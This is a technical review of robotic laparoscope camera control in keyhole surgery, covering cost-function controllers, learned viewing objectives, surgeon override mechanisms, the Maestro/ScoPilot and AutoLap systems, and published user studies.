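The first term penalises the target's distance from its desired position, and the second penalises the camera for being too near or too far. In the third term, *u* is the robot's joint speeds. In the fourth, ρ is the image's tilt angle from level. The controller predicts the errors over the next fraction of a second, picks the joint speeds that give the lowest total while respecting the pivot and speed limits, and then repeats the calculation with a new image.

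Published controllers differ in which terms they include. One in the comparison by Zhang and Li weighs image errors against joint motion and treats the pivot as a hard constraint. The controllers' aims resemble the standards for human camera work, which include centring, horizon, zoom and instrument visibility, according to *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*.

| Weight raised | Effect on the camera | Cost of raising it too far |
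|---|---|---|
| Centring, *w*₁ | Follows the target more closely | The picture moves with every gesture, and the tip travels further inside the body |
| Zoom, *w*₂ | Holds the set distance more strictly | The camera slides in and out as the hands separate and meet |
| Amount of motion, *w*₃ | Moves more slowly and smoothly | A fast instrument leaves the picture before the camera catches up |
| Level horizon, *w*₄ | Keeps the picture upright | With an angled lens, the controller has less freedom to look around a structure |

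The weights mean little on their own because the terms have different units. An error of 100 pixels adds 10,000 to the cost before weighting, while a distance error of 10 mm adds only 100. With equal weights, distance would have almost no effect on the controller's output.

Raising the motion weight slows the camera, but keeping it still requires a dead zone. Suppose each unit of movement reduces the error by *k* pixels. The lowest-cost movement then leaves a fraction *w*₃ / (*w*₁*k*² + *w*₃) of the error after each step. If *w*₃ equals *w*₁*k*², half the error remains after one step and a quarter after two, so the camera keeps moving towards the centre.

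A penalty on motion can also have unintended effects. In one of their simulations, Zhang and Li had the controller centre a stationary target with the least joint motion and set no distance. The controller centred the target but also pulled the laparoscope partly out, reducing the share of the rod inside the body from 34% to 22%. Withdrawing it took less joint motion than keeping it at the same depth, and no term in the task penalised withdrawal.

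### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any product. The focal length is 1,000 pixels. The target is 300 pixels to one side of the image centre and 80 mm in front of the lens, and the lens is 100 mm inside the pivot.

1. Rearranging the projection formula gives the target's sideways distance: 300 × 80 / 1,000 = 24 mm.
2. Measured from the pivot, the target is 100 + 80 = 180 mm along the rod's direction and 24 mm to the side. The rod points straight at it after a tilt of arctan(24/180), or 7.6 degrees.
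3. A tilt of 7.6 degrees is 0.133 radians, so the tip of the laparoscope sweeps 100 × 0.133, or about 13 mm.

A camera that could turn on the spot would need to turn 16.7 degrees. The laparoscope needs less than half of that because its tip also moves towards the target, but the tip travels 13 mm, and the picture does not show what lies beside the rod. With the laparoscope inserted deeper, so that the lens is 150 mm inside the pivot, and everything else unchanged, the tilt falls to 6.0 degrees but the tip's travel rises to about 16 mm.

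With a dead zone of radius 200 pixels, the camera stops as soon as the target reaches the edge of the zone, after a tilt of about 2.5 degrees and a sweep of about 4 mm. The camera moves a third as far as it would without one, but the surgeon accepts a target that is 200 pixels off centre. If the controller used separate boundaries for starting and stopping, and continued until the target was 50 pixels from the centre, the tilt would be 6.3 degrees and the sweep 11 mm.

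Speed limits also lengthen centring. With λ at 1 per second, the tip would start moving at about 13 mm per second. A limit of 5 mm per second would extend full centring to more than two and a half seconds.

### How accurately a recent system does this

*Hands-Free Camera Assistant* (2025) describes a controller that combines deep learning with a model of the robot's joints to maintain the pivot and adjust the view. In tests on various paths, the mean response time was under 2 seconds, the mean tracking error under 20 pixels and the mean depth error under 2.5 mm. The pivot error always stayed under 5 mm. The developers also added a virtual fixture, a software boundary that the camera may not cross, to prevent it from hitting tissue.

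At the worked example's focal length and distance, 20 pixels correspond to 1.6 mm, which is more than accurate enough for framing a view. The response time is more limiting, because an instrument moving at 2 cm per second covers 4 cm, or 500 pixels, in 2 seconds. The bound on the pivot error is ten times the peak that Zhang and Li found in simulation, though the set-ups differ and the harm would depend on how far the body wall gives. These figures show that the controller reached the positions set for it, but not whether a surgeon would have chosen them.

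### Learning the objective from rated views

Developers can ask people which views are good instead of writing an objective function by hand. Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues did this for removal of the rectum in *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery* (2021). The operation takes the camera through three quarters of the abdomen and down into the pelvis. One surgeon performed it 20 times on a life-size model with replaceable organs while a human assistant guided the camera.

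An expert then rated the view in each image. A "good" view let the surgeon work comfortably, with the region of interest in the centre. In a "neutral" view the surgeon could work, but the region was off centre. In a "poor" view the region was out of the picture and the surgeon could not work.

From these ratings and the recorded positions of the camera and instruments, the software learned to predict how an expert would rate a view. It used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, with a separate predictor for each step of the operation. During surgery, it generated possible camera positions, predicted a rating for each and moved the camera towards a good one. When the current view was already good, it considered only nearby positions. A person had to enter the current step of the operation, and external cameras tracked the instruments.

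Wagner and colleagues tested the method on two robots, a VIKY camera holder and a KUKA arm with seven joints. The VIKY learned from the human-guided operations. The KUKA arm went through three rounds of training on different data:

| KUKA arm trained on | Human-guided operations | Operations with the VIKY | Its own earlier operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average duration | 1,704 s | 1,406 s | 1,197 s |
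| View rated good | 38.6% | 49.4% | 56.2% |
| View rated poor | 7.9% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Time under automatic control | 62.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Switches to manual control | 21.8 | 10.4 | 14 |

The surgeon took over about half as often after the second round of training, which is the clearest result. The other results are weaker evidence of steady progression than they appear, because the last column covers a single operation and neither the duration nor the share of good views differed significantly between the first two rounds. Wagner and colleagues also acknowledge that the surgeon may have become faster by getting used to the robot.

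At first, the robot never slid the camera in or out, so the surgeon commanded those movements by hand. After training on the recordings, it moved the camera in by itself at the appropriate steps, although nobody had programmed it to. A hand-written controller would have needed a zoom rule for each of those steps.

However, the learned objective still partly relied on the older one, because the definition of a good view already required the region of interest to be central. The study also did not compare the robot with a camera that simply followed the instruments. It therefore shows that a robot can improve as measured by expert ratings, but not that using those ratings led to better views than a simple rule would have.

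### Learning from recorded camera movements

More recent systems learn from what camera operators did, without a rating for each view. Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to divide video of 109 gallbladder removals into events, such as an instrument pulling on tissue or smoke obscuring the view, and to group the events by how the camera had responded. This produced 12 recurring strategies, including holding still, re-centring, moving in and withdrawing to clean the lens. Three surgeons independently assigned sample clips to predefined strategy categories, and the groups matched their choices fairly well, with a purity of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1.

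These strategies then served as training labels for a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. Ten times a second, the model chooses whether to move the camera left or right, up or down, and in or out. The servoing law from the start of this section calculates the size of the movement 100 times a second and maintains the pivot. This division is sensible because a mistake by the network can send the camera in the wrong direction but cannot override the limits on speed or joint angle. On average, the camera took 7.7 seconds to bring a target to the desired position, slower than the human assistant, who could anticipate sudden movements.

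*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) trains a network to imitate an operator's camera movements instead of minimising an explicit picture error. The training data were 235 demonstrations, about 40 minutes in total, in which an operator steered the camera in response to one of six requests. The network takes the current pair of stereo images and the words of the request as input, and training minimised the difference between its movements and the operator's. According to the same paper, a 2025 system called EndoVLA had already learned to act on instructions, but only for tracking tasks.

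The developers tested each request ten times in a model abdomen. The camera succeeded every time at focusing on a region, pulling back for an overview and staying still. It found an instrument tip in eight of ten attempts, followed one in eight, and levelled the horizon in five. Successful attempts at following took 35 seconds on average, compared with 13 for the human operator. The network uses images from a single moment and keeps no record of where the camera has just pointed, which the developers say causes much of the trouble with finding and following instruments.

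If the cost function is hand-written, an engineer can make the camera move less by raising one weight. A controller trained by imitation has no such setting, so changing its behaviour usually means collecting new demonstrations. It may also copy the operators' bad habits.

### A centred view and a useful one

A controller can reduce all four terms of the cost function to zero and still give the surgeon a poor view. The instrument tip may be exactly centred while the shaft hides the vessel behind it, or smoke may fill the picture without changing the centring error. Zhou and colleagues' system handles smoke by leaving the camera in place during light fogging and withdrawing it for cleaning when fogging is severe or the lens is dirty. The whole sequence takes about 25 seconds.

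Anatomy outside the frame is a harder problem, because the controller receives no measurement of it. Moving the camera from 80 mm to 50 mm away reduces the visible area by about 60%, and the controller's objective has no term for the tissue lost from view. Requesting an overview partly addresses this, but the surgeon has to think of doing so. Gu and colleagues' software predicts which tissue the surgeon will work on next, so it takes account of more than the instruments' current position. *Iterative trocar-constrained laparoscope viewpoint search for enhanced surface coverage in 3D reconstruction*, from September 2026, describes a method with a different objective. The method searches for camera positions that the trocar allows and that would show more of the tissue surface, so that software can build a complete three-dimensional model. This suits inspection better than dissection, because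 a camera surveying the surroundings cannot also stay on the instruments.

Direction of view is missing from the objectives because centring, distance and a level horizon together use all four of the laparoscope's movements. With a straight lens, the controller therefore cannot also move the laparoscope to view a duct from its other side. An angled lens can centre the same tissue from different directions through different combinations of tilt and roll, but the controller then needs a criterion for choosing between them. Wagner and colleagues used a straight lens, although most surgeons prefer a 30-degree one for this operation, and they expect the angled lens to be a major challenge for their method. *Homography-based Visual Servoing with Remote Center of Motion* cites one attempt to control the viewing direction, in which an endoscope with six movements aligned its view at right angles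 to the tissue surface, which a standard rigid laparoscope cannot do freely.

Even the horizon is difficult to learn from images, because the inside of the abdomen has no clear sign of which way is up. This difficulty contributed to the language-conditioned system's 50% success rate. One of the 12 strategies that Zhou and colleagues found is to level the view by rolling the camera, but their model's three-part command to the controller does not include roll. Software can calculate roll from the robot's joints without a visual clue.

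Surgeons also differ in the views they prefer. Developers have mostly responded by letting the surgeon adjust the controller, for example by changing the weighting between the two instruments or saying "closer". Wagner and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn each surgeon's preferences over several operations, using the surgeon's manual corrections as training data. They have not tested this, as only one surgeon took part in their study. Corrections would also be an incomplete guide to preferences, because a surgeon may tolerate a mediocre view to avoid interrupting the operation.

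None of these controllers has a term for the patient's outcome. A complication may appear days after the operation and have many causes, so it can't guide a camera from one moment to the next. Wagner and colleagues did not even use the duration of the operation for training, because a single total can't be used to tell which movements were good. Developers instead assume that a better view leads to better surgery. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* cites some support for this from a simulation with 84 medical students, in which the quality of the camera work significantly affected the performance of the person operating. That study concerned human camera work as a whole, and it does not establish how many pixels of centring error would affect a patient's outcome.

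## How the surgeon starts, stops and overrides the camera

The surgeon needs a way to take back control of the camera because a well-centred view can still be the wrong one. An override is any action by the surgeon or the team that stops, replaces or corrects the automated motion. Overrides happen in routine operating as well as in emergencies. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, the surgeon took manual control of the KUKA arm more than ten times per operation on average.

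### Six control states

Manufacturers use their own names, but six states cover most camera systems.

| State | What the camera does | What usually leads into it | What usually leads out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing under power | The team has not started the system | Start-up and set-up |
| Armed | Stays still, with following ready to begin | Set-up is complete, or the surgeon has selected an instrument | A request to follow |
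| Following | Moves as the software decides | The surgeon's request | A stop command, a push on the arm, a lost instrument or a fault |
| Held | Stays where it is | A stop command, or the surgeon letting go | A new request, or a push on the arm |
| Surgeon moving | Goes where the hand, foot or voice directs | Force on the arm, or a manual command | The surgeon letting go |
| Fault | Stays locked by its brakes | A failed sensor, excessive speed or loss of power | A reset by the team |

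Most of these states look the same on the monitor. The picture is still when the camera is armed, held or in a fault state, and also when the camera is following but the instrument tip is inside the dead zone. In that last case, the next wide movement of the instrument will move the camera. The surgeon therefore needs another signal to tell the states apart.

A mistaken start can move the lens towards tissue that nobody is watching, while a mistaken stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds. It therefore makes sense to require a deliberate request before the camera starts following, and to let almost any action stop it.

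Some systems switch modes without any action by the surgeon. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues' camera, for example, goes into manual mode if it loses track of the instruments for long enough. A surgeon who then brings an instrument back into view may wait for the camera to follow it, even though automatic tracking has stopped.

### Ways to take back the camera

The table describes typical arrangements, and individual products differ.

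| Means | Who can reach it | What it stops | What the camera does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal or clutch | The surgeon | Following or, at a console, control of the instruments | Holds, or moves with the surgeon's hands while the pedal is down |
| Button or joystick | The surgeon with a free finger, or an assistant | The camera's present movement | Holds until the next command |
| Voice | Anyone whose speech the system accepts | The present movement, once the software recognises the word | Holds |
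| Foot tracking | The surgeon wearing the sensors | Movement, when the foot returns to a rest area | Holds |
| Pushing the arm | Anyone at the bedside with a free hand | Following, if the arm senses force | Moves with the hand, then holds or resumes following |
| Emergency stop | Anyone close to the button | Usually all powered movement of the robot | Stays locked until the team resets it |

Pedals leave the hands free, but surgeons often have other pedals on the floor, such as those for electrical cutting and sealing, and may press the wrong one if they don't look down. On a console, pressing the clutch to correct the view also stops the instruments, so the surgeon cannot use an instrument to control bleeding while doing so.

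Foot tracking removes the need for a pedal. Yang, Vadivelu and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of accuracy and efficiency of two control strategies*, tested it with 11 surgeons and trainees who steered a robot-held laparoscope in a training box. A camera under the table tracked markers on the foot within an area of 40 by 35 cm. Sliding the foot forwards, backwards or sideways tilted the laparoscope, and changing the angle of the ankle moved it in or out. Resting the foot in a 12 cm square in the middle stopped the tilting, and moving it outside the area paused control. The ankle could still move the laparoscope in or out while the foot was in the square, so the developers reduced the risk of this by ignoring ankle angles within 10 degrees of neutral.

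The same experiment compared a set of commands that allowed only one direction at a time with a set that also allowed combinations. Participants predicted the final view better with single directions and were no slower. This favours single-direction commands for an override, because a surgeon correcting an unwanted movement needs a predictable result. However, the participants were steering the camera themselves, not interrupting an automated one.

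Voice control leaves the surgeon's hands and feet free, but the software has to recognise a command before it can act, which is harder in a busy operating room. The language-conditioned system stayed still every time it was asked to, but this was in a model abdomen. A spoken "stop" is easier to use than a spoken correction.

Pushing the camera arm is the most direct method because the surgeon can stop the camera and reposition it in one movement. This requires a free hand and an arm that moves when pushed. An emergency stop works even if the other controls have failed, but it is a poor way to correct a view. If the robot also holds an instrument that pulls tissue aside, a stop that locks both arms also prevents the surgeon from repositioning that tissue.

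### Why the camera usually holds still

After nearly every kind of override, the camera stays where it is. The surgeon keeps a live picture from a position that was acceptable a moment ago and can plan the next movement from it. Holding still also means the system doesn't have to check for obstacles, as it would before retracting the camera, since an instrument or a fold of tissue may have moved behind the lens after it passed. Brakes can hold the arm without power or a working position sensor, but moving it further would rely on parts that may have failed.

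A stationary camera can still be dangerous because the operation continues around it. The surgeon may move an instrument out of view and touch an organ with it. Blood may cover the lens when the surgeon most needs to see. If the abdomen loses the gas that keeps it inflated, the tissue moves closer to the camera. If the lens was already touching something when the arm stopped, it stays in contact. In these cases someone has to move the camera promptly, and the system has to allow it.

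If the video freezes, the surgeon sees an old picture that may look normal while the instruments keep moving. Software that analyses the same video could also wrongly classify a moving instrument as motionless. The camera arm should stop following and the surgeon should stop operating, but no setting of the arm can ensure that the surgeon stops.

Automatic retreat suits a few predictable events, such as the lens cleaning that Zhou and colleagues automated. The surgeon has no useful view during part of the cleaning, so cleaning is safer when the instruments are away from delicate tissue.

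Designers also have to decide whether the camera resumes following instruments automatically after the surgeon corrects the view. If it resumes as soon as the surgeon lets go, it may undo the correction by returning to the instrument it was tracking. Waiting for a new request is usually safer, because the surgeon has just rejected the software's choice of view, but it means the surgeon has to make a request after every adjustment.

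### How ScoPilot works on the Maestro system

Moon Surgical's Maestro is a cart with two motorised arms that stands beside the operating table. One arm holds the laparoscope, and the other can hold an instrument that pulls tissue aside. ScoPilot, which the FDA cleared in March 2025, makes the laparoscope follow an instrument tip. The fullest public account of ScoPilot is the summary Moon Surgical wrote for the clearance file. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, reproduces it.

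When ScoPilot is off, the laparoscope moves only if someone applies force to its handle. Motors support the arm's weight, and the arm holds its position once the surgeon lets go. Anne Osdoit, the company's chief executive, says in Startups Magazine's *Moon Surgical* that "there's no foot pedal, there's no button, there's no clutch". Apte, in *Frontiers of Robotic Surgery*, gives a slightly different account, in which the arm locks when it detects that the motion has paused, which would matter to a surgeon who pauses without letting go.

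Not all independent descriptions match the company's. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, a review for the American surgical society SAGES, states that a foot pedal controls both arms. The clearance summary lists hand force and instrument following but no pedal, and is the better guide to the version the FDA cleared. The reviewers may have seen an earlier version.

With ScoPilot, the sequence is as follows:

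1. The surgeon commands the system to follow a chosen tool. The summary describes the feature as optional and on demand, but does not identify the control that starts it.
2. A device called a frame grabber captures the video from the laparoscope's camera and passes it to the software.
3. A machine-learned detector continuously finds the coordinates of the instruments in the picture. The software also calculates how the laparoscope has moved from one image to the next.
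4. The software generates a path for the arm within set safety limits, and the laparoscope follows the tip.
5. The surgeon can return to guiding the laparoscope by hand.

The detector does not learn during surgery, because Moon Surgical finalizes it before adding it to the product. Azagury, Leclerc and colleagues (2026) write in *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System* that surgeons switch ScoPilot on at their discretion and can adjust or override the camera whenever they wish. They give no figures for how often surgeons did either. The clearance summary does not specify whether, after a push, ScoPilot resumes following or waits for another request.

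ScoPilot can follow only instruments that it recognises. The March 2025 summary refers to detecting "all surgical tools", but the summary that the FDA published in June (FDA, 2025) refers to "known surgical tools". The June summary includes a plan, which the FDA authorised in advance, to add cautery hooks as a new class. A cautery hook cuts tissue with an electric current, and surgeons often use one to free the gallbladder. *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Azagury, Mercoli et al., 2026) describes operations in which the hook was the standard tool for dissection. If the version of ScoPilot used in those operations did not recognise hooks, the surgeon would have had to let the camera follow another instrument or position it by hand.

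Moon Surgical tested the detector on separate videos that included instrument brands absent from its training data. The detector met the company's accuracy targets, but the summary does not give those targets, so outsiders cannot compare it with the research systems described earlier. Moon Surgical also tested ScoPilot's delay, movement and response to faulty video, and ran trials on cadavers and with users.

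Several safeguards work whether or not ScoPilot is on. The motorised joints have duplicate position sensors, and the software limits speed, acceleration, motor current and torque. The brakes engage if the arm loses power or the system detects a fault. Pushing the arm would then presumably not move it, so the team would have to detach the laparoscope and hold it by hand.

Holding the view also depends on the laparoscope staying attached to the robot's arm. *Feasibility and Safety Study of the Use of a New Robot (Maestro™)* (Cadière, Himpens and colleagues, 2024) reports 50 operations in which surgeons moved Maestro's arms by hand. In the first operation, the magnet that fixed the laparoscope to the arm was too weak, and the laparoscope came off several times. None of the 50 patients had a complication that the researchers attributed to the robot.

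Moon Surgical makes broader claims than the FDA documents support. In Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Receives FDA Clearance for ScoPilot™ on Maestro*, Osdoit promises a "constantly optimal" field of view and says surgeons can "control three instruments with just two hands". Tests of detection, delay and movement can show that the camera follows an instrument's tip, but not that the tip is the best thing to look at.

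Moon Surgical (2026) announced version 2.7 of the Maestro software in June. It claims that ScoPilot provides better assistance after training on data from more instruments and clinical set-ups, and that its overall dataset covers more than 3,000 procedures. The new version also automates the positioning of the platform before surgery and adds a standby mode for moving it between rooms. The company announced no change to how surgeons start, stop or override the camera.

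### AutoLap as a comparison

AutoLap, the older Israeli system that follows instruments, does much the same job as ScoPilot but has different manual controls. Moon Surgical cited AutoLap as a predecessor when it applied to sell ScoPilot, so the clearance summary compares the two.

| | Maestro with ScoPilot | AutoLap |
|---|---|---|
| Manual movement | Force on the handle | A joystick, or a separate button for manual movement |
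| Automatic movement | Follows a chosen tool on command | Follows a chosen tool on command |
| How developers built the tip detector | Machine learning | Computer vision |
| Response to a fault | Brakes lock the arm | Motors shut down if the load is too heavy; other responses unknown |
| Maximum load | 2 kg | 0.6 kg |

Moon Surgical, a competitor, wrote the AutoLap column partly from a redacted file, and admits that it knows little about how AutoLap handles faults. *Make an Impact With Small Moves*, from AORN, a US association of operating-room nurses, also supports the main points. The surgeon tags an instrument for AutoLap to follow, and can still move the laparoscope by hand while the robot holds it.

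On Maestro, a surgeon can take over by pushing the camera into position, as at any other time. AutoLap's joystick works through a small hand-held unit, so the surgeon can move the camera without reaching for the arm but has to find the right button. The heavy-load shutdown protects the arm and the patient, but a surgeon who pushed hard enough to trigger it would stop the camera instead of moving it to a better view.

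### How far the camera travels before it stops

The time that a person takes to react sets a limit on any override. Suppose the tip of the laparoscope is moving at 20 mm per second towards tissue. The surgeon needs 1.0 second to notice and press a control, and the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to stop. If the tip keeps its full speed until the end, it travels:

20 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 24 mm

If the arm slows evenly during the last 0.2 seconds, the distance is 22 mm. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any product. Most of the distance in this example comes from the surgeon's reaction time, since the tip covers 20 of the 24 mm before the arm receives the command. Halving the arm's stopping time would save 2 mm, while halving the reaction time would save 10 mm.

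The next table varies the speed and the reaction time and keeps the stopping time at 0.2 seconds.

| Speed of the tip | Reaction in 0.5 s | Reaction in 1.0 s | Reaction in 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/s | 3.5 mm | 6 mm | 16 mm |
| 8 mm/s | 5.6 mm | 9.6 mm | 25.6 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 14 mm | 24 mm | 64 mm |

The middle row corresponds roughly to the foot-controlled robot of Yang and colleagues, which tilted at up to 0.08 radians per second. With 100 mm of the laparoscope inside the body, the tip moves sideways at up to 8 mm per second. A surgeon concentrating on a needle could plausibly take three seconds to realise that the camera is moving for the wrong reason and react.

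Designers can work backwards from the distance to tissue to find a safe speed. If the nearest tissue is 10 mm away and the whole response takes 1.2 seconds, the tip should move no faster than 10 / 1.2, or about 8 mm per second. In ordinary use, a slower camera takes longer to catch up with an instrument.

An automatic boundary can stop the camera without waiting for the surgeon to react. The foot-controlled robot stops and displays a warning when it reaches the edge of its permitted workspace. At 20 mm per second, an arm that began stopping immediately would travel at most 4 mm further. However, a fixed boundary protects only tissue that stays outside it, and organs move during an operation.

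### Why a surgeon may not override in time

The calculation assumes that the surgeon notices the problem. A sudden jump is obvious, but the surgeon may mistake a slow drift for normal following, especially if the instrument tip stays near the centre while important anatomy moves out of the frame. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss evidence against it, makes this mistake more likely.

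The surgeon may also be mistaken about which state the camera is in, an error called mode confusion. For example, a surgeon who believes the camera is held may pull an instrument back to exchange it. If the camera is still following, it may withdraw with the instrument and leave the operating site. If the surgeon wrongly believes the camera is following, the instrument can move out of view because the camera stays still. Even a surgeon who knows that following is on may have forgotten which instrument the camera is tracking.

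A clear indicator helps only if the surgeon looks at it. Maestro has eight status lights on its arms and on a part of the cart that the FDA summary calls the lighthouse, and it shows alerts on a touchscreen. Innolitics also reproduces an application for an earlier design change that added a "System Hold Status Indication". A surgeon who is watching the laparoscope's picture may not see lights elsewhere in the room. The edge of that picture could show the camera's state and the name of the instrument it is following. The surgeon is already looking there, but would have more to read. A short sound at each change of state would also help if the team could tell it apart from other alarms.

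Overriding the camera is harder when both of the surgeon's hands are occupied. In an interview for NVIDIA's podcast, Osdoit explains that a surgeon with two hands and four instruments has to let go of one to move another, and presents automation as the solution. The surgeon may also need to push the camera arm aside while one hand is holding a bleeding vessel closed and the other is holding a needle. If the camera follows an instrument, the surgeon can steer it by moving that instrument, but this is least attractive when the instrument is holding something delicate. A voice command or a pedal is therefore a useful second means of override, even on an arm that is easy to push by hand.

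After an override, the person who takes over the camera may be out of practice. In conventional surgery, trainees learn camera work by holding the laparoscope for long periods. A team that uses a robot for most operations gets less of this practice, and is most likely to need it when the robot has failed or the anatomy is too unusual for the software. The person taking over may have to clean the lens, find the instruments and level the picture while the surgeon deals with a complication.

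This argument is based on how people usually lose skills, not on measurements of surgical teams that have used automated cameras for years. In eight of the 50 operations that Cadière and colleagues report, a young surgeon operated while the senior surgeon assisted. Because the robot held the camera, the senior surgeon could concentrate on teaching. Trainees may therefore lose practice with the camera but gain practice at operating. Hospitals could preserve both kinds of practice by scheduling some operations with a hand-held laparoscope and rehearsing how to remove the laparoscope from a locked arm.

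Taking over from the robot requires enough staff as well as skilled staff. Cadière and colleagues list a smaller team as an advantage of the robot, and Osdoit suggests that it could make keyhole surgery possible at night or at weekends, when staff are scarce. With a smaller team, there may be nobody free to hold the camera if the arm locks. A hospital that reduces staffing because of the robot needs to decide beforehand who will take over the camera.

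### When the console surgeon and the bedside assistant disagree

In a teleoperated system, the surgeon and the bedside assistant may have good reasons to want different things from the camera. The surgeon at the console sees the tissue in detail but has a poor view of the arms outside the patient. The assistant can see that an arm is pressing on the patient's leg or is about to hit another arm, but may not know why the surgeon wants a particular view. Cadière and colleagues point out that the two can communicate only by speech because of the distance between them.

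Although the surgeon normally directs the operation, a workable rule is that either the surgeon or the bedside assistant can stop the camera, but only one of them can move it at a time. Stopping should take priority because it preserves the live picture and gives them time to talk. If the surgeon could overrule the assistant's stop from the console, the assistant could not prevent an injury that the surgeon was unable to see.

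The rule is harder to apply when the surgeon needs the camera to move. Suppose bleeding has begun just outside the camera's view, and the assistant stops the arm because it is pressing on the patient. The surgeon cannot find the source without a new view, but moving the arm further may injure the patient. The assistant may be able to free the arm by hand. Control should then return to the console only when both the surgeon and the assistant have confirmed it. If control returned automatically, the arm could start moving while the assistant's hand was still on it.

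With a bedside robot such as Maestro, the surgeon and the assistant can both reach the arm. The force sensors register a push but presumably cannot show who pushed or whether someone leaned on the arm by accident. If the surgeon is using the camera to follow an instrument and the assistant pushes the laparoscope away from the patient's ribs, the software has no basis for deciding whose input should take priority. The team can reduce the risk by agreeing before the first cut who may move the camera, and by having anyone who touches the arm say so aloud.

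## What user studies have measured

Researchers testing robotic cameras have mostly measured operating time, workload and how long the instruments stay in view. Recent studies in patients have tested Maestro, but they do not separate the effect of ScoPilot, its instrument-following function, from that of a steady robotic arm. The experiments that isolate automatic camera movement were small and used training boards or animal tissue.

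### Studies in patients

Two French studies by Azagury and colleagues, both from May 2026, compare Maestro with conventional keyhole surgery. The first compares 79 robot-assisted gallbladder removals, done from October 2023 to September 2024, with the last 79 that the same two surgeons did before the robot arrived. The second matches each of 54 gastric bypasses done with Maestro to a conventional one by the same surgeon, on a patient of similar age, weight and general health.

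Neither paper reports how often the surgeons switched ScoPilot on, and it may not have been available for every operation. In November 2024, *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* described automatic following as part of Maestro's newest version, which was then approved only in Europe. The two studies therefore tested a two-armed holder whose camera may sometimes have moved automatically.

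Two other series had no comparison group. Cadière and colleagues reported the 50 operations in which surgeons moved the arms by hand. *Emerging robotic platforms in gynecologic surgery*, a 2026 review, summarises a French series of 45 "solo surgery" operations with Maestro at several hospitals. The operations took 44 minutes on average, and one had to be converted to another technique. The review gives no separate results for camera following.

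### Experiments on automatic camera movement

*SCAN* (Da Col, Mariani and colleagues, 2020) describes a System for Camera Autonomous Navigation that uses joint readings to follow the instruments. The system runs on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the da Vinci robot. Twelve people with no medical training placed eight rings on pegs in alphabetical order, twice in each of three camera control modes. In manual mode, they held down a pedal and steered the camera by hand. In semi-autonomous mode, they could also press a pedal to trigger an automatic movement. In autonomous mode, the camera followed the instruments continuously.

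Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, tested autonomous camera control with urologists. The task was to build a replacement bladder from 30 cm of pig bowel, which meant measuring the bowel, marking where to cut it and sewing it into shape. Each urologist was to do this twice, once with manual and once with autonomous control, in random order. Twelve urologists started and ten finished.

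In *Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System* (2024), Paul, Jawad and colleagues compared automated camera control with a human camera operator. Twenty people used spoken instructions to direct a da Vinci camera to where they had to work. Software moved the camera in one condition, and the operator moved it in the other.

### Trials of robotic holding

Two randomised trials are sometimes relevant to the same questions, but they tested robotic camera holders, not autonomous camera control. In *Evaluation of a remote-controlled laparoscopic camera holder for basic laparoscopic skills acquisition*, Amin, Aydin and colleagues (2020) assigned 40 medical students to train with either a FreeHand robotic holder or a human camera assistant. A person with a joypad moved the FreeHand on the student's instructions, so no software chose the view.

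The second trial, *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control* (2019), randomised 30 abdominal operations at two Dutch hospitals to AutoLap or a human assistant. AutoLap can follow instruments, but the paper describes the surgeon steering the camera and reports no use of automatic following.

| Study | Tested with the robot | Compared with | Who or what moved the robotic camera |
|---|---|---|---|
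| Azagury and colleagues, gallbladder | 79 operations | 79 earlier operations | Surgeon's hand, or ScoPilot if on |
| Azagury and colleagues, gastric bypass | 54 operations | 54 matched operations | Surgeon's hand, or ScoPilot if on |
| Cadière and colleagues | 50 operations | Nothing | Surgeon's hand |
| Da Col and colleagues, rings | 12 non-medical volunteers | The same people, manual control | Software, continuously or on request |
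| Da Col and colleagues, bladder | 10 urologists | The same people, manual control | Software, continuously |
| Paul and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The same people, human operator | Software, adjusted by voice |
| Amin and colleagues | 20 students | 20 students with a human assistant | A person with a joypad |
| *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control* | 15 operations | 15 operations with a human assistant | Surgeon; automatic following not reported |

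### Time

Gastric bypass took 62.9 minutes on average with Maestro and 75.9 minutes without it, a reduction of 17%. Azagury and colleagues report a reduction of 19.3%. Their abstract gives the conventional time as 75.1 minutes, and they seem to have divided the difference by the Maestro time instead of the conventional time.

A saving of 13 minutes would matter to a hospital, but the camera may not have caused it. Maestro's second arm held tissue, which freed the assistant for other work. The study was meant to cover first-time bypasses, but the conventional group included at least one patient whose earlier stomach reduction was converted into a bypass, which is usually a harder operation. However, one surgeon had used Maestro only once before the study and the other nine times, so they may not yet have been using it as well as they could.

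Gallbladder removal took 29 minutes on average with or without the Maestro robot. Azagury and colleagues emphasise that the times varied less with Maestro (standard deviation 10.1 minutes, against 15.5 without it). Predictable times make operating lists easier to plan, but several unusually long operations account for much of the variation in the group without the robot. Nobody graded how difficult the cases were, so the patients in those operations may have had more inflamed gallbladders.

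The statistical test for the difference in spread also assumes that operating times follow a bell curve. They evidently did not, since the lower limit for conventional surgery on the paper's control chart is minus 18 minutes. A few long operations can make the result of this kind of test look more conclusive than it is.

In the ring task, volunteers placed more rings per second with autonomous control than with manual control (p = 0.019 in the first round and 0.004 in the second; a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). Semi-autonomous control was no better than manual. The task suited the autonomous camera because a ring counted only if the camera was within 10 cm of the peg. In single-instrument mode, the software kept the camera 10 cm from the instrument, while volunteers using manual control had to position it themselves.

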